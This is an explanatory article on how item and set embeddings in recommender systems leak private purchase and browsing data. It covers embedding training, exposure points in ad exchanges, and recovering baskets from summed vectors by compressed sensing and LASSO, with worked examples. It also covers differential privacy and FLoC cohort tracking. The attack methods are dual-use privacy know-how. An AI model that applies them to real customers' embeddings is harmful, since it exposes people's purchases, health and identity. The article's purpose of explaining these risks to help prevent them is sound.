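# Privacy leakage from item and set embeddings in recommender systems, and how to prevent it

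## What item and set embeddings are, and where they are exposed

Recommender systems choose which products, films or apps an online service shows to each customer. Most of them represent each item in their catalogue as a vector (a list of numbers), called an *item embedding*. A *user embedding* is a vector that represents one person. Companies compute these vectors from records of what people bought, watched or clicked, or from product descriptions. They store the vectors and share them with other firms, often assuming that the numbers don't reveal anything about individuals.

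Whether that assumption holds depends on how much of the original record someone could recover from the embeddings, which varies with how the company made them.

### How shops learn item embeddings

Grbovic, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2016), in *E-commerce in Your Inbox*, described a method called prod2vec, which they built at Yahoo to choose ads for Yahoo Mail. It borrows from word2vec, a technique that learns word vectors by predicting each word's neighbours in a sentence. In prod2vec a customer's purchases, in order of time, take the place of the sentence. From each product $p_i$ the model tries to predict the products up to $c$ places before and after it, and training adjusts the vectors to make this sum as large as possible:

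$$\sum_{s}\ \sum_{i}\ \sum_{0 < |j| \le c} \log P(p_{i+j} \mid p_i), \qquad P(p_{i+j} \mid p_i) = \frac{\exp(v_{p_i} \cdot v'_{p_{i+j}})}{\sum_{p} \exp(v_{p_i} \cdot v'_{p})}$$

Here $s$ runs over the customers' purchase sequences, $i$ over the places in each sequence, and $j$ over the distances to the neighbours on either side. Every product has two vectors, $v$ for when it is used to predict a neighbour and $v'$ for when it is the target. The dot between them is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The denominator runs over the whole catalogue, which is slow to compute with millions of products, so in practice training uses negative sampling, which raises the score of pairs that customers bought near each other and lowers the score of a few random pairs.

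Yahoo trained a model on e-mail receipts covering 280.7 million purchases by 29 million people at 172 shops. The model gave each of 2.1 million products a vector of 300 numbers. The nearest neighbours of a study guide for the US medical licensing exam were other exam books and flash cards. The model also placed matching paper plates, cups and invitations near a packet of *Frozen* napkins. It learned these groupings from the receipts alone, without product labels, and a reader can guess what each group of purchases suggests about the buyer.

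The products on a receipt have no natural order, so Kraus and Feuerriegel (2019) ignored order in *Personalized Purchase Prediction of Market Baskets with Wasserstein-Based Sequence Matching*. Their model predicts each product in a basket from every other product in it, then averages each product's two vectors to get its embedding.

What do the vectors end up storing? Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Understandings of Product Embedding for E-commerce Machine Learning*, who worked at Walmart and Instacart, give a precise answer for models of this family. The vectors compress a table of relatedness scores, one for each pair of products $i$ and $j$:

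$$R_{ij} = \log \frac{n\, N_{ij}}{N_i\, N_j}$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $N_i$ and $N_j$ count the records with each product, and $N_{ij}$ counts those with both. Suppose a shop has 1,000 baskets on file. Prenatal vitamins appear in 20 of them, nappies in 50 and running shoes in 100. Chance alone would put vitamins and nappies together in one basket, but the shop finds them together in ten, so $R = \log 10 \approx 2.3$. Vitamins and running shoes share two baskets, exactly what chance predicts, and their score is 0. Training pulls the first pair together and leaves the second pair alone. With three numbers per product, the result might look like this (the values are invented):

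| Product | Item embedding |
|---|---|
| Prenatal vitamins | (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) |
| Nappies | (0.8, 0.0, 0.5) |
| Running shoes | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) |
| Energy gels | (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) |
| Paperback novel | (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) |

The dot product of the vitamins and nappies vectors is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Dividing this by the lengths of the two vectors gives their cosine similarity, 0.94, where 1 means they point the same way. For vitamins and running shoes, the cosine similarity is only 0.24.

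Services that collect ratings often use matrix factorization instead, a method that became popular after its success in the Netflix recommendation contest, as Vasile, Smirnova and Conneau (2016), in *Meta-Prod2Vec*, recall. The ratings form a large table $M$ with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most of its cells are empty. The method looks for a vector $u_i$ for each user and $v_j$ for each item whose dot product comes close to the rating in every cell that has one:

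$$\min_{U,V} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{rated}} (u_i \cdot v_j - M_{ij})^2 + \lambda \left(\|U\|^2 + \|V\|^2\right)$$

The term with $\lambda$ keeps the numbers small. For an item the user has not yet rated, the same dot product is the predicted score, and the system recommends the items with the highest scores.

A common training procedure holds the item vectors fixed and solves for the users, then holds the users fixed and solves for the items, and repeats. Curmei, Krichene and colleagues (2023), in *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features*, write out the user step, which in its plain form is

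$$u_i = \Big(\sum_{j} v_j v_j^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_{j} M_{ij}\, v_j$$

with both sums running over the items that user $i$ rated. Two consequences matter for privacy. A person's vector depends on nothing except that person's ratings and the item table, so anyone who holds the table can compute the vector that any supposed history would produce, and compare. The item step has the same form with the roles reversed, and each item's vector is therefore a function of the particular people who rated it.

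A shop can compute item embeddings without customer data by feeding each product's title or description to a pretrained language model and keeping the output vector. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, tested six freely available models of this kind, which output 384 or 768 numbers per item. The calculation uses no purchases, so the embeddings contain no information about customers. But product descriptions are easy to find, and an outsider with a similar description and the same model can compute nearly the same vector.

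### From items to a person

A *set embedding* is one vector computed from an unordered set of items, such as a basket, a viewing history or the apps on a phone. The simplest recipe adds up the item embeddings. For a customer who bought prenatal vitamins, nappies and running shoes,

$$(0.9, 0.1, 0.2) + (0.8, 0.0, 0.5) + (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) = (1.8, 1.0, 0.8)$$

Addition gives the same total in any order, so the vector contains no information about the order of the purchases. It still contains some information about how many there were, because sums tend to grow with each item. Taking the mean removes most of this information. The mean here is (0.60, 0.33, 0.27), and a customer who bought two of each product would have the same mean. Resheff and Shahar (2018), in *Fusing Multifaceted Transaction Data for User Modeling and Demographic Prediction*, used the mean to turn each customer's bank transactions,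 which varied in number, into a vector of fixed length.

Attention pooling is a weighted mean in which the system computes the weights from the items themselves. In a basic version it holds a learned query vector $q$ and gives item $i$ the weight

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot v_i)}{\sum_{k} \exp(q \cdot v_k)}$$

If $q$ = (1, 0, 0), the vitamins get a weight of 0.42, the nappies 0.38 and the shoes 0.19, and the set embedding is roughly (0.71, 0.21, 0.30). The order of the items in the basket doesn't affect the embedding unless the system adds information about position. The weights affect what an observer could recover, because an item with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the embedding.

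A recommender can use a set embedding directly as a user embedding. The sum above has a dot product of 1.40 with energy gels and 1.10 with the paperback, so this customer would see the gels first.

Some systems do not pool item vectors. Kraus and Feuerriegel keep a basket as a collection of separate item vectors and compare two baskets by the least effort needed to turn one collection into the other. These vectors are useful for prediction, but anyone who also has the item table can match them to items and recover the basket's contents.

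### Where the vectors leave the company's control

Testing or protecting such a system requires a *threat model*, a description of what an attacker can see, already knows, and wants to learn. The attacker may want to recover the items behind a vector (*embedding inversion*), identify the person behind it (*re-identification*), infer a trait such as gender, age or illness (*attribute inference*), or confirm that a certain person or purchase was in the training data (*membership inference*). The main points of exposure differ in which of these attacks they make possible.

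| What leaves | Who sees it | What an observer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Item table | Partners; in some designs every user's device | Which products the vectors stand for; presence in the training data |
| User or set embedding | Service providers, advertisers, data buyers | Items, traits, and identity if a second record matches |
| Training updates from a device | The server that collects them | Items the person used or bought |
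| Recommendation list | Anyone who can see the person's screen or feed | Traits, past purchases, presence in the training data |
| Browser identifier sent with a product page | Advertising and tracking companies | Identity, together with the products viewed |

A company may publish its item table on purpose. In the design of Curmei and colleagues, the platform sends all item embeddings to every user, so that each device can compute its owner's vector and recommendations locally. The user vectors stay on the devices, but the item table can still leak private information because it is learned from users' ratings. If only three people ever rated a niche book, those three determine its vector. Curmei and colleagues therefore want protection that holds even if all the other users pool what they know against one person.

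Beková and Alves report that companies frequently pass user vectors as well as item vectors to outside service providers, and the advertising industry is now writing a common format for exchanging them. IAB Tech Lab's *Agentic Audiences*, a draft standard that began as a proposal by the data company LiveRamp, defines how automated buyers and sellers of advertising exchange vectors that encode who a user is, what the user is doing and how the user responds to ads. Hann (2026), in *Is the future agentic?*, reports that these vectors contain 256 to 1,024 numbers and that live use was limited in March 2026.

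The documentation of Prebid's *Agentic Audiences Real-Time Data Module*, an add-on to software that publishers use to auction their ad space, describes how one such vector enters a bid request, the message that invites advertisers to bid for the space. The web page reads the vector from the browser's local storage, or from a cookie if the storage is empty, and adds it to the request unchanged if the visitor's consent settings allow it. The request also includes the vector's length, its type and the name of the model that produced it, so a recipient can learn which embedding model was used. Beková and Alves had to assume that their attacker knows this.

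*Federated training* keeps the data on users' devices and sends only model updates to a server. An update can still reveal which items produced it, so the server's operator also counts as an observer.

Recommender systems usually compute recommendation lists from vectors, though the lists themselves contain none. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) infers gender, age and occupation from such lists. In one scenario the analyst has only the items' ID numbers, and in others also their embeddings. An item embedding table that seemed harmless when the company shared it can therefore help someone interpret a list obtained elsewhere.

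Personal details sent through the browser can link the products a shopper views to that shopper's identity. In *I Know What You Bought Last Summer*, Vlachogiannakis, Papadogiannakis and colleagues (2025) registered an invented customer at 200 popular online shops in July 2024, filled a basket at each and stopped just before paying. They searched the browser's traffic for the customer's details, in plain text and in common encodings, and found that 57 of the shops sent at least one detail to a third party. Thirty-seven sent the e-mail address to Facebook, often as a hash (a fixed-length code computed from the address), and some of these messages included the product page's URL. The true number may be higher, because data that a shop's own server sends to a partner never passes through the browser.

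Hashing the identifier does little to help, because the same e-mail address always gives the same hash, and a company that already has the address can compute the hash and look for a match. If a user embedding arrives with such an identifier attached, the recipient doesn't need to re-identify anyone.

### The belief that vectors are safe

Beková and Alves attribute the trust in embeddings to their many dimensions and the fact that people cannot read them. In 2018, Resheff and Shahar were already recommending their user representation as a "privacy maintaining user model" that could stand in for sensitive transaction records. Yet the network that produced it predicted a customer's gender correctly 86.2 percent of the time, against 68.0 percent for always guessing "male". They had trained the network to predict demographics, so the result does not measure how much a vector built for another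 purpose would leak. It does show that an unreadable vector can hold a trait in a form that a classifier finds easily. IAB Tech Lab similarly promises today that embeddings can represent intent "without exposing raw user data".

Prod2vec-style training is designed to preserve what people buy together, which is also the information that gives away a pregnancy or a course of study. Xu and colleagues prove that, in an information-theoretic sense, this training yields the best compression of the relatedness scores for the chosen number of dimensions. A vector of a few hundred numbers cannot hold every detail of a long history, and the recipient does not get dates, prices or order numbers. But an attacker can identify purchases without decoding the vector, by computing the vectors of likely candidates and comparing them, as with a hashed e-mail address. The five products in the example allow ten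 different baskets of three, and all ten have different sums, so the sum identifies the basket.

### Measuring a leak

An attack that predicts a trait gives each person a score. Accuracy is a poor summary of these scores because it depends on how common the trait is. In Resheff and Shahar's data, 68 percent of the customers were men, so a program that always guessed "man" would have been right 68 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often report the *AUC*, the chance that the attack scores a random person with the trait above a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. For example, if an attack gives two pregnant customers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three other customers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a pregnant customer with one of the others. The attack scores the pregnant customer higher in five of them, so the AUC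 is 5/6, or 0.83.

For an attack that ranks candidates, such as all the products that a vector might stand for, the usual measure is the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer. If the right product comes first for one vector, second for another and tenth for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. An attack that always puts the right answer first scores 1, while random ranking among 1,000 candidates scores about 0.0075. An MRR of 0.5 can mean that the right answer usually comes second, or that the attack ranks the right answer first for half of the items and fails on the rest. The second case is much worse for the people whose items are identified.

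### Differential privacy, for one item or a whole history

AUC and MRR describe how well a particular attack did. A better attack may come along next year, and *differential privacy* is a way to limit all attacks in advance. It is a property of the procedure that computes a release, and the procedure must involve some randomness, normally added noise. Curmei and colleagues use the standard definition. A randomized algorithm $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every two adjacent datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set of outputs $Y$,

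$$\Pr[A(D) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in Y] + \delta$$

When $\delta = 0$, no output may be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with one dataset as with the other, so when $\varepsilon$ is small, an observer learns little from the output about which dataset the company had. The factor is 1.11 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon = 10$, which guarantees very little privacy. According to Curmei and colleagues, studies typically report $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 10. The small $\delta$ allows the bound to fail slightly, and researchers usually keep it below one divided by the number of users.

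Two products that both claim "differential privacy with epsilon 0.1" can offer very different protection, depending on which datasets count as adjacent. Under *item-level* privacy, which Curmei and colleagues call rating-level, adjacent datasets differ in a single rating or purchase. Under *user-level* privacy, they differ in everything that one person contributed. The item-level guarantee is much weaker for anyone with a long history, because the limits add up. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each purchase, a customer with 100 purchases has a total $\varepsilon$ of up to 10.

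In the earlier set embedding example, swapping the prenatal vitamins for the paperback changes the sum from (1.8, 1.0, 0.8) to (1.0, 1.1, 1.5). Item-level noise has to be large enough to make those two vectors hard to tell apart. User-level noise has to make the first vector hard to tell apart from that of any other basket the customer might have had, including one that shares no product with it. That much noise can leave the vector with little use for recommendation.

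Curmei and colleagues protect the item table at user level, and anything later computed from that table alone keeps the protection. The guarantee does not cover a customer's own vector, which the device computes from the exact ratings without noise. This is safe as long as the vector stays on the device. An app that sent the vector to an advertiser would need *local differential privacy*, in which the device adds noise before any data reach the company.

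## Recovering the items in a set from its embedding

Anyone who has the item table can often use standard statistical methods to recover the exact list of a customer's purchases from the sum of their item embeddings. This can work even when the catalogue contains 100,000 products and the sum has only 300 numbers, because each customer buys very few of the products.

### The sum as a set of equations

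Place the item vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$, and write a person's purchases as a list $x$ with one entry per product, 1 for each product bought and 0 for the rest. The set embedding is then $y = Ax$. For the basket of prenatal vitamins, nappies and running shoes from the previous section,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.8\\1.0\\0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.8&0.1&0.2&0.1\\0.1&0.0&0.9&0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.5&0.1&0.3&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

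The attacker knows $y$ and $A$ and wants to find $x$. The three equations in five unknowns have infinitely many solutions if the unknowns can be any numbers. If they can only be 0 or 1, there are 32 possible baskets, and only one of them gives this sum.

A real catalogue has too many possible baskets to try them all, so an attacker might build up a guess one product at a time. The dot products of $y$ with the five items are 1.88 for the vitamins, 1.84 for the nappies, 1.16 for the shoes, 1.40 for the energy gels and 1.10 for the novel. The attacker picks the vitamins, which score highest, and subtracts their vector, leaving (0.9, 0.9, 0.6). The gels now score highest, at 1.08, and subtracting them leaves (0.7, 0.1, 0.3). Subtracting the nappies next leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.2). A correct answer would leave zeros, so the attacker knows the guess is wrong. Swapping the gels for the most similar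 product, the running shoes, leaves exactly zero. Similar products are easy to confuse, but the attacker can check a guess without seeing a purchase record.

*Generating Bags of Words from the Sums of their Word Embeddings* (White, Togneri and colleagues, 2016) uses a greedy method to recover the words of a sentence from the sum of their vectors. It also proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

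NP-hardness alone does not protect the set, because it concerns the worst cases, and typical cases can be easy. Cryptographers learned this in the early 1980s from "knapsack" encryption schemes, as recounted in *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik, 2019). Like a summed embedding, the encrypted message in these schemes was the sum of a secret selection from a public list of numbers. The designers relied on the hardness of recovering the selection, but other researchers broke several of the schemes within a few years.

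### How many items a vector can hold

Specifying a basket of 36 products chosen from 100,000 takes about 460 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible baskets. An embedding of 300 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 9,600 bits, about 20 times as many as are needed to specify the basket.

Having room doesn't guarantee that an attacker can find the basket. That question belongs to compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list that is mostly zeros from a few weighted sums of its entries. Looking directly for the shortest basket that fits $y$ is too slow. The usual substitute is to look for the solution with the smallest total weight:

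$$\min_x \sum_i |x_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax = y$$

Computers solve this quickly even for large catalogues. Mousavi, Rezaee and Ayanzadeh (2019), in *A Survey on Compressive Sensing*, set out when it gives the right answer. A sufficient condition is that $A$ roughly preserves the length of every list with few non-zero entries:

$$(1-\delta)\,\|x\|^2 \le \|Ax\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|x\|^2$$

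Two baskets of $k$ products differ in at most $2k$ places. If $A$ preserves the length of lists with up to $2k$ non-zero entries, two different baskets cannot have the same embedding, and with a small enough $\delta$ the quick method finds the right one. Random item vectors meet the condition with high probability once the number of dimensions $d$ satisfies

$$d \ge C\,k \ln(en/k)$$

where $n$ is the size of the catalogue, $e$ is 2.718 and $C$ is a constant. The required dimension is therefore of order $k \log(n/k)$. It grows almost in proportion to the size of the basket but barely depends on the size of the catalogue. With $C = 1$, an assumption that is good for comparisons but not for exact limits, 300 numbers would be enough for 33 items out of 100,000. For the 2.1 million products in Yahoo's prod2vec table, they would be enough for 24. A catalogue 21 times as large costs the attacker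 only about a quarter of the items.

### From two words to thirty-six

The experiment closest to recovering the items in a shopping basket from its embedding used words instead of products. *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li, 2018) averaged word vectors from a dictionary of 100,000 entries, each with 300 numbers, and compared three ways of recovering the words from the average.

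The simplest method, listing the dictionary entries nearest to the average, recovered only two words. As the set grows, words that resemble several members start to outrank the members. For example, the word closest to the average of 90 fruits was "fruit".

LASSO, a standard statistical method for finding solutions with few non-zero entries, recovered five. It minimizes

$$\|Ax - y\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |x_i|$$

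so it tolerates a small mismatch in exchange for a shorter list. The setting $\lambda$ controls the exchange. If $\lambda$ is too large, LASSO drops words that belong to the set, and if it is too small, LASSO lets in words that don't. Summers-Stay and colleagues used 0.02 here.

They recovered 36 words by running LASSO over the whole range of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 instead of choosing a single value, which takes little computation with a technique called screening. They collected every word that received some weight anywhere in that range, kept the 300 with the highest weights, and solved the original equations for only those words. With as many equations as unknowns, there is only one solution, and it gives the true members their exact weights and every other word zero. LASSO therefore only has to include all 36 words among the 300 candidates.

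For a dictionary of 10,000 entries, Summers-Stay and colleagues also calculated the theoretical limits of this kind of recovery, and their experiments matched these fairly well:

| Dimensions | Perfect recovery for sets smaller than | Recovery in most cases up to |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 11 |
| 300 | 11 | 41 |
| 600 | 25 | 97 |

Sets of related words were easier to recover. With a dictionary of 538,116 words, the method recovered about 20 words chosen at random, but more than 90 when the researchers picked one word and averaged a random half of its nearest neighbours. The counting argument may explain why related words were easier even though similar vectors are the ones that an attacker confuses. Picking 20 words from the whole dictionary takes about 320 bits, whereas picking 90 from a neighbourhood of 180 takes only 176, plus 19 to identify the neighbourhood. The method also kept working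 when the researchers added noise to the average.

### What carries over to products

The same algebra applies to products, and prod2vec learns their embeddings the way word2vec learns word embeddings. Baskets also tend to contain related products, like the sets of words in the easier of the two word tests. Purchases concentrate on popular products, so an attacker who tries those first has fewer bits to recover than the counting argument assumes.

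The attacker can also use the fact that a product is either in the basket or not. *Action Assembly* (Tessler, Zahavy et al., 2019) measured how much this helps in a program built to play a text adventure game. The program had to recover commands of up to four words, from a vocabulary of 112, using only the sum of their 50-dimensional vectors. Some words had nearly identical vectors, with cosine similarity as high as 0.97. A common greedy method that allows fractional weights failed even without noise. A version that added only whole words, and kept the 20 best partial answers at each step instead of one, recovered the commands even under considerable noise, but took about twenty times as long to run.

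Other differences make a customer's basket harder to recover. Shops sell many near-duplicates, such as one shirt in six colours, and some recommenders use far fewer than 300 dimensions. By the rough formula above, a 64-dimensional embedding would be enough to recover only about six items out of 100,000. Beková and Alves observe that research on leaks from recommenders has mostly been about traits and membership, so there is less direct evidence about baskets. A company can get its own evidence by running the screening method on its item table with real baskets of different sizes.

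### Embeddings that are not plain sums

Many systems pass the items through a neural network before or after pooling them, so $y = Ax$ no longer holds exactly. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, were among the first to treat the recovery of inputs from such embeddings as a privacy problem. They used four language models to embed 100,000 sentences from books, with each model turning each sentence into one vector, and then attacked the vectors.

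An attacker with full access to a text embedding model first learns a linear map from its output back to the plain average of the word vectors, then solves a LASSO problem with non-negative weights to recover the words. This attack reached an F1 score, which combines the share of guessed words that are right with the share of true words found, of 50 to 63 percent. An attacker who can only submit text and see the resulting vectors trains a second network to predict the words from the vector. With 200,000 of the attacker's own sentences as training data, this reached 55 to 74 percent, and training on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the score by less than five points. A later section covers text embeddings, but these attacks also suit a purchase history because they recover an unordered set and need only example inputs and outputs.

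Song and Raghunathan also tried to defend against inversion by training the embedding model against a simulated attacker, but this reduced the success of inversion by only about 30 percent.

Newer work is evidence that deep networks preserve the information in their inputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, almost surely give different inputs different final vectors, provided that the network starts from random weights and uses smooth activation functions. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two inputs with the same vector. Some recommenders use the same kind of network to read a purchase history in order, with products in place of words.

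Their recovery algorithm tries each possible next word and keeps the one that reproduces the observed vector. It needs the vector at every position in the text, and they left recovery from only the final vector to future work. A company that shares one pooled vector per customer is therefore safe from this algorithm, but not from a trained attack like Song and Raghunathan's. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the vectors at all positions, and treats the remaining difficulty as computational, since only one input can be correct. Output scores can also leak information. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) reconstructs large parts of a user's prompt from them.

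### Large sets

Set size is the obstacle to recovery with the firmest basis. By the counting argument, a 9,600-bit embedding cannot distinguish all baskets of more than about 1,200 items out of 100,000, so no algorithm can always recover a history that long. For histories below that limit but longer than the 36 items that Summers-Stay and colleagues recovered, a customer's privacy depends on the attacker not having a better algorithm than theirs.

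Decoding algorithms have improved. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compared ten ways of decoding sums of random vectors with 500 entries. For an alphabet of 100 symbols, combining LASSO with step-by-step subtraction recovered 1.26 bits of information per dimension, while the best earlier result was 0.60. The combination needed several orders of magnitude more computation than the simplest method, but an attacker with one interesting target might well accept that.

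Repeated releases can remove the protection that a long purchase history provides. If a company sends a partner the updated sum every week, the partner can subtract last week's vector from this week's to get the sum for only the new purchases. Likewise, an attacker who already knows half of someone's purchases can subtract their embeddings and then has only the other half to recover.

Even when single items are out of reach, a long history gives away habits. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, who work at Amazon, describe a user embedding as a mixture

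$$u \approx \sum_m w_m d_m$$

where each $m$ is a behavioural mode such as "dog lover" or "new parent", $d_m$ is the average embedding of purchases typical of that mode, and $w_m$ is its share of the person's shopping. There are far fewer modes than products, so this is a much smaller puzzle, and the item table isn't necessary. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few of many possible directions, and trained it on the user embeddings alone.

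In a test on 100,000 synthetic shoppers with a median of 55 orders each and 75 planted modes, the method found all 75 modes in averaged product embeddings and 73 in embeddings from a transformer. A second test used real records from 5,027 American consumers and searched their embeddings with plain-English queries for people who had recently become parents or moved house. The top of the ranking contained 5.3 times as many of these people as a random selection would. Naming the modes required the purchase histories of some example users.

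The formula is exact only on average, but the vector gets closer to the value it gives as the number of purchases grows. A longer history therefore makes the exact list of purchases harder to recover, but it also makes the person's habits easier to infer.

### Near-duplicates

If two products have the same vector, no method can tell which one is in the basket. If their vectors are only close, recovery can still work well outside the range that the guarantees cover. Mousavi and colleagues give a theorem that guarantees recovery for sets smaller than $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the highest cosine similarity between any two items. In the five-product example, $\mu$ is 0.96, so the theorem covers only baskets of one, yet the sum was enough to identify a basket of three.

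Confusion between near-duplicates also protects little of value. An attacker who cannot distinguish two pack sizes of the same medicine still learns which medicine it is. The confusion would help only if very different products shared a vector, and item embeddings are designed to give such products different vectors.

### A secret item table

The attacker cannot set up the equations without the table $A$, so keeping it secret seriously hinders the attack. A company can expose the table by sending it to users' devices or by computing it with a public language model. It can also expose the table by computing a basket's embedding as a plain sum of item vectors. The embedding of a basket with one item is then that item's vector, so someone who can create accounts and see their embeddings can copy the table product by product.

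An incomplete or slightly wrong copy of the dictionary $A$ is still useful to an attacker. Summers-Stay and colleagues note that a vector missing from the dictionary acts like noise, which their method tolerates, and Mousavi and colleagues describe variants that correct errors in $A$ while solving for $x$. Keeping the dictionary secret makes the attack harder, but the attacker needs to obtain a copy only once, and a single leak exposes every embedding the company has already shared.

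### Averages and attention weights

An attacker can work out how many items are in a set even if its embedding is an average rather than a sum. The screening method returns the weights along with the items, so 36 equal weights of 1/36 show that the set has 36 items. The attacker can also multiply the average by 2, 3, 4 and so on until the result exactly matches the sum for some basket. In the example, multiplying (0.60, 0.33, 0.27) by three gives the original sum, apart from rounding. The only remaining ambiguity is whether the customer bought one of each item or two of each, because both baskets have the same average.

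Attention pooling also produces a weighted sum, so LASSO can recover all the items except those with a weight near zero. The weights depend on what the customer bought and how the company trained the model, so nobody can guarantee that the items LASSO misses will be the sensitive ones.

### Rounding and noise

Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32 changes it by about 1 percent of the typical spread of the values, which is far too little to prevent recovery. Rounding helps only when it is much coarser. If the company keeps one bit per number, an embedding of 300 numbers holds 300 bits. Identifying 36 items out of 100,000 takes 460 bits, so full recovery is impossible for most baskets of that size. But identifying ten items takes only 144 bits, so a small basket could still be recovered, and compressed sensing has methods for one-bit data.

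Rounding does rule out one attack. Gamarnik and colleagues show that, with whole-number weights and enough precision, a fast algorithm can recover the entire list from a single number. But in the classic version of the result, a catalogue of 1,000 items requires numbers more than 500,000 bits long.

For random noise, Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, worked out where recovery stops. They assumed random item vectors and a basket that is small compared with the catalogue. The number of dimensions an attacker needs is then

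$$d^* = \frac{2k \ln(n/k)}{\ln(1 + k/\sigma^2)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each dimension. This is approximately the information in the basket divided by the most information that one noisy number can carry. For 36 items out of 100,000 in 300 dimensions, each number has to carry about 1.5 bits. That remains possible until the noise is a little over a third as long as the clean embedding. The theorem describes the limit of very large catalogues, so the figure is only a guide.

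With slightly more than $d^*$ dimensions, the best possible method recovers almost the whole basket, but with slightly fewer, no method recovers any fixed fraction of it. A company that adds just enough noise to make a test attack fail may therefore have almost no safety margin. An attacker who already knows a few of the purchases has fewer left to find and needs fewer dimensions, so the same embedding may be above the threshold for that attacker.

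Noise that prevents an attacker from recovering a full basket can still let them answer easier questions about it. Deciding between two candidate baskets takes one bit of information, instead of the 460 needed for full recovery, so an attacker who only wants to know whether a customer's last order included a pregnancy test may still succeed. To prevent this, a company has to choose the amount of noise to meet a differential privacy guarantee, as some noisy set encodings do, rather than just to defeat a particular attack.

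## Releasing a user's set of items in private form

An attacker can often decode a plain sum of item embeddings, so a company that wants to share what a customer bought, installed or visited needs a safer encoding. It should let the recipient learn something useful about the set without being sure about any single item in it. Google tried one such scheme on Chrome users in 2021, and researchers found serious weaknesses in it. Other methods add calibrated noise to guarantee differential privacy, but the guarantee usually covers only one item, and hiding a whole history takes far more noise.

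### How FLoC grouped people

Advertisers follow people across the web with third-party cookies, identifiers that a company with content on many sites can read on each of them. In 2020 Google proposed to replace them with Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC, which despite its name used no federated learning. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, describe the version that Google tested:

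1. The browser lists the domains that its user visited in the past seven days.
2. It turns this set into a SimHash, a string of bits that tends to be similar for similar sets.
3. A central server sorts all users' SimHashes and divides them into cohorts of at least 2,000 people whose hashes begin with the same bits.
4. Any website that asks the browser receives the number of the user's cohort.

A SimHash is a set embedding with very coarse rounding. The browser computes a pseudo-random vector from each domain's name, adds up the vectors, and keeps only the sign of each number, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, give an example with five numbers per domain, rounded here to one decimal place:

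| Position | Google | YouTube | Facebook | Sum | SimHash bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Second | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Third | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Fifth | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1 |

Replacing Facebook with Netflix flips only the third bit.

In the 2021 trial, browsers computed 50-bit SimHashes, and the server used the first 13 to 20 bits to form 33,872 cohorts. Google blocked 2.3 percent of these cohorts because their members visited a sensitive category of site, such as medical or religious, much more often than the general population did.

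### Tracking people by their cohorts

One cohort number contains about 15 bits of information, far too little to record a week of browsing. But the number changes as a person's browsing changes, and two weeks of numbers contain up to 30 bits, enough to distinguish a billion people. An advertiser present on two websites could save each visitor's number every week in each site's own storage, then match the sequences to recognize the same person on both sites.

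Berke and Calacci tested FLoC on a year of browsing records from 93,808 American computers, which the market research company comScore collected in 2017. They split the records into 305,312 four-week stretches and ran FLoC on each week with Google's minimum cohort size. More than half of the stretches had a unique sequence of cohort numbers after three weeks, and 95 percent did after four.

The real system would probably have protected privacy less well. The test data produced only about 100 cohorts a week, against 33,872 in Google's trial. Because the minimum cohort size stayed at 2,000, adding users created more cohorts and made cohort sequences more distinctive. Information about the visitor's browser or location made them even more distinctive.

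Berke and Calacci found that cohorts did not concentrate people of one race or income group more than chance would, even though browsing differed significantly between these groups. They used the same measure that Google had used to block sensitive cohorts, and they caution that this measure may not capture the whole risk.

### From a hash back to a history

Turati and colleagues attacked the hash itself. Their first attack uses integer programming, a standard optimization technique, to search a list of candidate domains for a subset whose sums all have the right signs. Given 32 candidates, it matched a 15-bit SimHash 64 percent of the time, in about five seconds.

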